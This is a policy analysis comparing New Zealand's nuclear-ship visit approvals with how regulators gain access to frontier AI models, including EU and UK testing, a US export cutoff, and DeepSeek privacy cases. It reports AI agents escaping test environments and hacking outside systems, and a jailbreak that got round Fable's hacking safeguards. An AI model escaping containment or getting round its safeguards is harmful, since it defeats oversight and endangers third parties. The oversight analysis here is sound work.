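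On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the Navy to remove tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battle, from its surface ships, attack submarines and aircraft. In July 1992 Bush announced that the removal was complete. Kristensen believes that the political problems caused by port visits, including those in New Zealand and Denmark, were one reason for the decision.

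Britain made a similar change and settled its dispute with New Zealand almost at once. In December 1991 the British prime minister told Parliament that New Zealand's prime minister agreed there was "now no reason for British warships not to visit" (Hansard, 1991).

The United States waited another quarter of a century to send a ship, although by then it was saying openly that its surface ships had no nuclear weapons. Besides its standard NCND statement, the U.S. Department of Defense gives its staff a reply to use when asked about nuclear-capable ships, saying that its general policy is not to deploy nuclear weapons on them. Anyone who believes that reply can work out most of what the NCND statement leaves out, so after 1992 NCND kept little secret about a visiting destroyer. The one-fleet policy and the damaged relationship did more than NCND to keep the ships away.

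Relations with the United States recovered slowly. New Zealand sent troops to Afghanistan, and the two countries signed declarations on closer cooperation in 2010 and 2012. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta visited New Zealand in 2012 and eased restrictions on its navy's use of American bases, while New Zealand's defence minister insisted that the nuclear policy would not change.

New Zealand's navy was planning an international review for its 75th anniversary in November 2016, which gave the Americans a friendly occasion to return. Neither government gave up its policy. That May, the US ambassador said that if an American ship came, the United States would still neither confirm nor deny that it carried nuclear weapons. In June, New Zealand's foreign minister repeated that the country did not ask visitors whether their ships were nuclear-armed.

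### How officials reached a judgment

The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2022) released its advice on several ship visits in response to a public request. Its nine-page submission on the American ship, the USS Sampson, is dated 26 August 2016.

Officials first used the US Navy's website and *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a standard reference book, to establish that the ship was an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, one of 62 in service. They listed its missiles, guns, torpedoes and helicopters, and noted that its Tomahawk cruise missiles had conventional warheads. They concluded that section 11 did not apply because the ship was powered by four gas turbines.

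The officials then considered American policy, citing Bush's order and the announcement that the Navy had carried it out. They also checked what had happened to the nuclear version of the Tomahawk missile. A Navy instruction from 2010 mentioned it but the 2013 version did not, which the officials took as evidence that the Navy had withdrawn the missile.

The officials relied on the Federation of American Scientists, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for outside opinion. These sources are less independent of one another than they appear, because Kristensen wrote or co-wrote the work cited from at least two of them. The officials also consulted the Defence Force, the Ministry of Defence and the National Assessments Bureau, and reported that no secret information available to them contradicted their conclusion.

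They concluded that no American surface ship carried nuclear weapons, so they needed to know little about the Sampson beyond its class. Their procedure did not involve inspecting the ship or questioning the United States.

Officials had to look more closely at the individual ship in India's case. When India asked to send the patrol vessel INS Sumitra to the same review, they noted that India had developed a ship-launched missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. But the missile needed an obvious launch platform on the flight deck, which India had fitted to two ships of a different class, so officials were satisfied about the Sumitra.

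They were satisfied about several Chinese ships as well, but the ministry blacked out parts of its reasoning to protect national security and foreign relations. A gatekeeper that judges for itself may end up keeping some of its reasoning secret, and the public then has to trust the gatekeeper instead of the visitor.

The recommended approval for the Sampson covered the dates of its visit, with five days' leeway on either side. Another visit would need a new assessment, and the ministry handled about six requests a year.

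John Key, the prime minister, announced the approval in October 2016, and the NZ Herald noted his careful wording. Key passed on his officials' advice that the ship was not nuclear-powered. When it came to weapons, he said only that the law required him to be satisfied and that he had approved the visit after considering their advice, which left listeners to infer that the ship carried no nuclear weapons. But Key also said he was "100 percent confident" that it carried none, according to The Seattle Times' *US warship to visit New Zealand and end 30-year stalemate*. Washington had objected to this kind of statement in the 1980s, but the ship came anyway. RNZ's *US navy destroyer cleared to visit NZ* (2016) reported that it was the first American naval visit since 1983.

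### Evidence that may go out of date

Officials could not use the same argument for every future American ship. Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, expect the United States to return nuclear cruise missiles to sea, which would end the general policy that made the Sampson easy to clear. The U.S. Navy's *President Trump Announces New Battleship* (2025) describes a planned surface ship that could launch such a missile.

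That battleship is an easy case for New Zealand, because ExchangeMonitor's *Shipbuilding plan reveals battleship will be nuclear powered and armed* (2026) reports that it will have nuclear propulsion, which section 11 bans. The same ban covers American attack submarines, which are also nuclear-powered. An ordinary destroyer would be harder to judge if some surface ships in its fleet again carried nuclear weapons. Officials would then have to consider its class, role and route, much as the intelligence bureau did in 1984.

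New Zealand seems unlikely to solve the problem by dropping the rule. In June 2026 Prime Minister Christopher Luxon said the nuclear-free position "won't be changing" (The Straits Times, *New Zealand Prime Minister Luxon vows to keep nuclear-free stance*). A month later the new US ambassador said he would love to see nuclear ships in New Zealand waters but had noticed no appetite for change (Otago Daily Times, *US ambassador targets nuclear-free policy*, 2026).

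### How far the comparison with AI holds

Secrecy serves security in both cases, because a thief could misuse a model's weights and an enemy could use a list of nuclear-armed ships. It also helps AI developers and navies avoid awkward questions.

A regulator could also copy section 9. In the hacking case, the law could let it admit a model only if it was satisfied, on all the information available, that the model could not give substantial help with a serious cyberattack. The developer would not have to hand anything over, which would weaken its complaint that the law forces it to give up trade secrets. But it would risk having its model refused if the available evidence was too weak.

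A regulator can test a model from outside, which would give it one large advantage over Lange, who had no way to test the Buchanan from the shore.

Its evidence would go out of date much faster, though. New Zealand's officials relied partly on a 25-year-old order when they cleared the Sampson. A developer may replace a model within months, and the replacement can have abilities the old one lacked.

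Judging a model by its class also works less well for the strongest models. If testers have found that much larger and more capable models cannot carry out an attack, a regulator can reasonably be satisfied that a small model can't either, without seeing its internals. The regulator cannot reason this way about a model more capable than any tested before.

The United States could also remove the nuclear weapons from its ships, after which it had little left to hide. A developer cannot remove a skill from a model as cleanly, and although it can add safeguards, much of the evidence about whether they will work is inside the company.

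Refusing entry by default gave New Zealand little leverage, because the US Navy could easily do without its ports and cared more about the example that complying would set for Australia and Japan. A large AI developer might likewise give up a small market if showing its internals to one regulator would lead regulators in bigger markets to demand the same.

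## European and British regulators seeking access to frontier models

AI developers would find it much harder to give up the European Union market than the US Navy found it to give up New Zealand's ports. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to require developers to let it inspect a model's internals. Britain has no such power, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models only when developers agree. In 2026 both sought access to the same models, especially Anthropic's Mythos series, and Britain usually got it first. In September neither could get access to the newest Mythos model, and the US government seems to have blocked Britain's access.

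### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws better than most human experts. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* describes how Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme gave a preview version only to a small group of mainly American companies, so that they could repair their software first. The European Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed, according to its spokesman Thomas Regnier.

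Anthropic had a sensible reason to keep the group small, since each new user could misuse the model or let someone steal it. But European companies and public bodies run much of the same software as American ones, and those outside the group would have less warning of flaws in that software. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former Commission official, warned that selective distribution created a bottleneck that could affect Europe's technological sovereignty.

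The Commission had little to bargain with. In April the law firm CMS doubted whether the EU had any authority over the model. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that the AI Act applies to models on the EU market and to systems whose output people use in the EU. It is unclear whether that includes a model that is blocked in Europe but used to hack European systems. Anthropic could probably also have relied on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market.

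A regulator's usual threat is to block a product from its market, but that would have had little effect with Mythos because Anthropic was already withholding the model from Europe. The European Commission's leverage came from Anthropic's other models, which Europeans could buy, and from the powers the Commission would gain in August.

### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's

OpenAI was the first to offer access. On 11 May, Regnier said the company was "proactively offering" the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it marketed for finding software vulnerabilities. European businesses, governments and cyber authorities would also get access. Sharecast News (2026) reported that talks with Anthropic were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings.

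OpenAI, which offered the European Commission access to its new model, said it wanted Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure to be "properly defended". It also had a commercial interest in selling to them, and the offer made its rival Anthropic look secretive. A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to discuss the risks from Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice". IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also quotes Regnier warning that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

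Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Over the following weekend it told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

This roughly fits the economic argument about silence. Once one developer had opened up, the other developer's refusal stood out more, and that developer made an offer within three weeks. But the Commission's warning and the approach of August could explain the timing just as well.

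Anthropic's offer did not let ENISA start testing Mythos right away. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source close to the talks as saying that the two sides now had to agree on "secure access" on the European side. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards before anyone could use the model, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency did not yet have access. So the EU was responsible for at least some of the remaining delay. In mid-June the US export-control order also temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* reports that ENISA and Anthropic met again on 18 June, a few days after the order.

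On 10 September a Commission spokesperson said that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). ENISA had already received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). More than three months had passed since Anthropic's offer. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners, but ENISA did not have it (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

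### What ENISA received

In these talks, "access" meant permission to use the model under security conditions. Reports of the arrangement do not suggest that ENISA got the weights, the training data or Anthropic's test records. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this is probably no more than black-box access. It could still be much better than an ordinary customer's access, because Anthropic gives some Glasswing partners versions with relaxed safeguards.

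ENISA, a cybersecurity agency that supports the Commission, cannot admit a model to the European market or keep one out. It joined a programme that Anthropic runs. To examine Mythos as a regulator, the AI Office would have to use its own powers to order an evaluation.

Unlike the developer in the hacking case, Anthropic said that its model was very good at hacking, and nobody in Brussels seems to have doubted it. So ENISA was not checking a disputed claim about the model's abilities either. Running the model could show ENISA which European systems the model could break into, and so what their owners needed to fix. It could not show whether Anthropic was keeping the model away from attackers, which was the safety claim behind the restricted release.

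Officials could infer something about Mythos 5.1's capabilities from results for Mythos 5, since a later version will usually be at least as capable. They could infer much less about how well Mythos 5.1's safeguards worked, because Anthropic could have changed those between versions.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August. In guidance on its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission said it preferred to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and might use its formal powers where these were not enough. About three weeks later, the office sent its first formal requests for information.

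Lawyers have given two dates for the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler, who writes as a representative of AI providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, posted on LinkedIn about the Commission's enforcement on the weekend of 29 August, and somebody may have mistaken the date of the post for the date of the requests.

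The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Virkkunen later said it had sent questions about safety and security to about ten developers of the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's total better.

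TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that Regnier at first refused to name the recipients because these were "simple requests for information" and talks with all of them were continuing. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Refusing even a "simple" request can itself lead to a fine, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web.

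The security questions covered how developers protect their models, whether they run them in environments the models can't escape, how outsiders evaluate them, and how developers monitor their use. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. She said the models are now so advanced that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time. This guidance might be more useful than the companies' answers, since it could help settle what the Code of Practice means by "appropriate" access.

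### Agents that left their test environments

The Commission was also dealing with more urgent security incidents. In mid-July an AI agent built on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment, so the models were connected to the internet when they should have been in a simulation. They got in fairly easily, through weak passwords and poorly protected services, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

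OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. Officials said on 31 July that they expected more information and would decide later whether to follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent the companies requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office, to discuss models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor.

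The Commission then asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had had effects, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

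Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that on 4 December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good legal defence. Some lawyers say that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Commission could act only after something had gone wrong. Bloomberg's sources described another theory, that the companies broke the law by failing to assess the risks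 of internal research properly. If a court accepted that theory, the Commission could ask about a developer's private testing before any model had escaped, which would give it access to much of what developers keep secret.

Punishing accidents during safety tests is risky. Anthropic's models escaped while an outside company was measuring how well they could hack, the kind of test regulators want developers to run. If developers that report accidents are fined and those that conceal them usually aren't, some will test less or report less. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating prompt reports leniently and fining companies for incidents they hide.

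The requests also leave the Commission relying on what companies write about themselves. In a November open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The letter, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and evaluation results. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

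### Britain loses early access and gets it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time the company had excluded AISI from pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Publicly, the government was calmer and noted that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

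Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", a statement that did not explain why. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but wrote that AISI could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". AISI's own tests of two versions of Mythos Preview had shown that a small change in version can matter, though an institute with limited staff might reasonably skip a minor release.

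A likely explanation appeared later in September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarises a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

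This is a coherent security argument. If a new model can find flaws in software that the US government uses, giving foreign testers early access increases the risk that the model or its findings could leak before the flaws are fixed. The argument is weaker as a reason to make an ally with a specialist laboratory wait, since British systems have many of the same flaws. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that description only if American testers had already finished with the model or Washington had made an exception.

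On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to the Telegraph, he had lobbied the US government to change its policy. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

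The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google makes that model, and the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement did not show that AISI had regained access to Anthropic's models. AISI's report of 2 December included results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, so AISI must have had early access to an Anthropic model again by the end of November.

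### Who could say yes

The two agencies' experience with the same models was quite different.

| Model | Release | ENISA | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected organisations | No access reported | Tested |
| Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | Testing by 10 September | Tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | Testing by 10 September | Tested before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, to selected organisations | No access as of 10 September | Not tested before release |

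AISI had more success than European regulators in getting access to Mythos, and its lack of legal powers may be part of the reason. It had worked with the developers since 2023 and already had secure ways of handling their models. Because AISI can't issue fines, a developer that shows it a model gets a skilled outside test and risks some bad publicity, while showing the same model to a European agency may help the Commission build a case against the developer.

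It is hard to tell how much the prospect of the Commission's powers changed what developers did. Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers began, soon after Regnier said publicly that the Commission would use them if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the Commission early about the July incidents. But OpenAI had offered its model in May without being compelled to, and both companies had signed the Code of Practice, which already committed them to report serious incidents. The best evidence against a large effect is that ENISA still didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out, a month after the powers began.

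The Commission had not announced any order for access to the model, so those powers were not fully tested. Anthropic might have challenged such an order by arguing that a model available only to American organisations was not on the European market. The powers are more useful for getting information about models that Europeans can already buy. For those models, the Commission could turn voluntary talks into formal requests, and it received replies within about three months.

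The US government can put much more pressure on an American developer than the European Commission can. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, 40% of it from abroad. The Commission could fine it at most €600 million. An order that stopped all its foreign sales would cost it the same amount in about 27 days. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it will have to pay the fine, the expected cost equals a little over eight days of lost foreign sales. A request from Washington can persuade a company that has just seen the government use export controls, even if the request has no legal force.

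The US government can also pressure the Commission. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, according to The Next Web. A formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic could start a similar dispute, and European officials have to weigh that risk against what they expect to learn.

American control over access also makes a developer's refusal harder to interpret. In early September, British officials knew that Anthropic had withheld a model but didn't know about the White House's request, and they suspected protectionism. A more suspicious observer could have concluded that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. If the company was following the request, its refusal was almost no evidence about Mythos 5.1 itself. A developer also can't dispel such suspicions by explaining its refusal if its government wants the request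 kept private.

A regulator should find out early whether the developer is free to grant access. If it isn't, a larger fine or a better enclave won't help much, and the regulator's government has to negotiate with the developer's, as Britain's did. This may be harder for the EU, because the Commission would be asking for the US government's help while preparing cases against two leading American AI companies.

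## Access cut off first and evidence examined afterwards

Gatekeepers usually ask for evidence before a product arrives or while it is on sale, but a gatekeeper that is worried enough can cut off access first and examine the evidence later. The US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic in June 2026, and Italy and South Korea did it to the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025.

### The order of 12 June 2026

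Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the company needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

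The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but not American users. Anthropic still cut off everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. the same day.

Export law let the department move this fast. According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

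These rules fit an online AI model badly. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the weights stay on American servers and only their use crosses a border. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. The order was also an odd response to a failed safeguard, because such a failure would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one. It worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones.

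### Evidence the government kept to itself

In most disputes over AI models, the developer withholds the evidence, but here the government did. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

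Two news agencies saw the letter and described it differently. Bloomberg's story, carried by The Straits Times, said the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that Lutnick had cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Lutnick could cite the risk the law required him to name without explaining what about these models had created it.

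A report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, seems to have triggered the cutoff. The researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon showed the findings to Anthropic first, then called officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies contacted the administration.

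Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, faced questions about this in Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. No other departments had reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

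The government had a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but that did not justify hiding the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem. If a developer withheld evidence from the one party that needed it, a regulator could fairly suspect that the evidence was weak. Suspecting the government of the same is less justified here, because Anthropic already had Amazon's report and lacked only confirmation that the order was based on nothing else. Officials were also writing a letter within a day of the first call, so they may not have had a written case to show.

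### Conflicting accounts

Most of what the public knows about the day comes from unnamed people on each side, as reported by Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026), The Irish Times, and Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

| Question | Administration | Anthropic and people close to it | Others |
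|---|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the launch? | No public answer | The company gave notice several times and nobody objected | Agencies in the same department had tested and approved Fable days earlier, people close to the matter told The Irish Times |
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, in the version Fox Business reported | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do | A security expert who read Amazon's report told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it |
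| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Officials spent hours asking it to withdraw the model, and it was dismissive | The government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and no details; it never refused to fix anything | No independent account of the calls |

The two versions of the calls differ less than they seem to, because Amodei reportedly refused to withdraw the model, which is different from refusing to repair it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), citing Politico, describes him arguing on the phone that the bypass was narrow. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials thought they had "proof" and considered the controls a last resort.

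It is easier to settle whether the jailbreak was dangerous, because anyone with the report can give the same tasks to other models. Anthropic did so and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only "minor" vulnerabilities. Its later account added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration.

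This is strong evidence if Anthropic reported it correctly, though the company had an interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who spoke to Axios, agreed with it after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they argued that the jailbreak allowed only a security review of code and that models like Mythos are not uniquely good at hacking. It is unclear how many of them had read Amazon's report. The government has never published a test showing the opposite, so outsiders can compare Anthropic's evidence only with officials' assertions.

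### How the models came back

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on 15 June. A US official told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute. Security experts warned that such fixes take weeks and that new jailbreaks might still appear.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the report together. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the behaviour Amazon had found. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often, so some ordinary coding and debugging work goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

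Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, the company CAISI was testing. If this account is accurate, it supports lifting the order but weakens the case for having issued it, since Fable had the old safeguards on 12 June.

Lutnick partly reopened access on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable remained unavailable. The model with fewer safeguards returned first because officials could check who was on a list more easily than they could judge whether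 a safeguard would hold against the whole public. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time", and it was not clear how Anthropic had answered the original concerns.

The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick listed three things Anthropic had agreed to do: look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that he could restore the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Lutnick also wrote on X that the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox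 Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Anthropic's list of commitments was longer. It promised government testers early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help. It also promised computing power for government tests and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this was new, but for nearly two years the company had already been letting US agencies test models before release.

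The dispute also showed that there was no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one that scores four things: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic and the administration had disagreed mostly about the first. With a common scale, they would have known which test to run, though not what the result would be.

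### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder form of the same restriction before its model went on sale. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for the limit. Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to advise against even a staggered launch until other agencies had signed off, according to The Information's reporting, summarised in Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

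No order required any of this, but OpenAI was deciding while its main rival's best public model was still offline. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the limited preview the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. It objected to making such a process "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

OpenAI also published some of its evidence. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "critical" threshold for cyber abilities, but conceded that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model.

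CAISI then ran more tests, with OpenAI's technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and the public release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter described the result as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The denial was formally correct, because Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. But it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement a week earlier that the government had worked to "approve" Fable, or with an official's remark to Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

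Altman was more positive after the release. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If the changes were substantial, the 13-day delay may have improved safety.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The two actions against DeepSeek concerned the company's handling of personal data rather than its model's abilities. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a verifier could download the models and test what they can do. Outsiders had a much harder time seeing what happened to the messages people typed into the app.

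Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies behind DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. It asked which personal data they collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, whether they stored the data in China, and what they used to train the system. The Garante gave them 20 days to answer (*AI*, 2025).

According to the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the companies replied within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply entirely insufficient, ordered them the same day to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

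The Garante needed very little technical evidence. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it applied the part of EU data protection law that covers foreign companies offering services to people in the EU. It found that the companies had broken their duty to cooperate by leaving the main questions unanswered, and that their privacy policy was available only in English and left out required information. Anyone could check the policy online, and the companies' own reply proved that they had not cooperated. D'Ottavio notes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* that the restriction was definitive, so it stays in force unless the authority or a court changes it.

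South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also sent DeepSeek questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. On 15 February the app was removed from South Korean app stores at the commission's recommendation, but people who already had it could keep using it, and the website still worked.

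The commission investigated while new downloads were suspended. On 24 April it announced that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts there earlier that month. It revised its privacy policy for Korean users, and downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they had stopped.

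The outcomes probably differed more because of DeepSeek's answers than because of the regulators' methods. In South Korea the company accepted that the law applied, so it and the regulator could discuss what to change. In Italy the company denied that the law applied, and no change to the app could have settled that disagreement. South Korea's partial closure also disrupted users less, although it did nothing to protect existing users during the commission's investigation.

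### What closing first achieved

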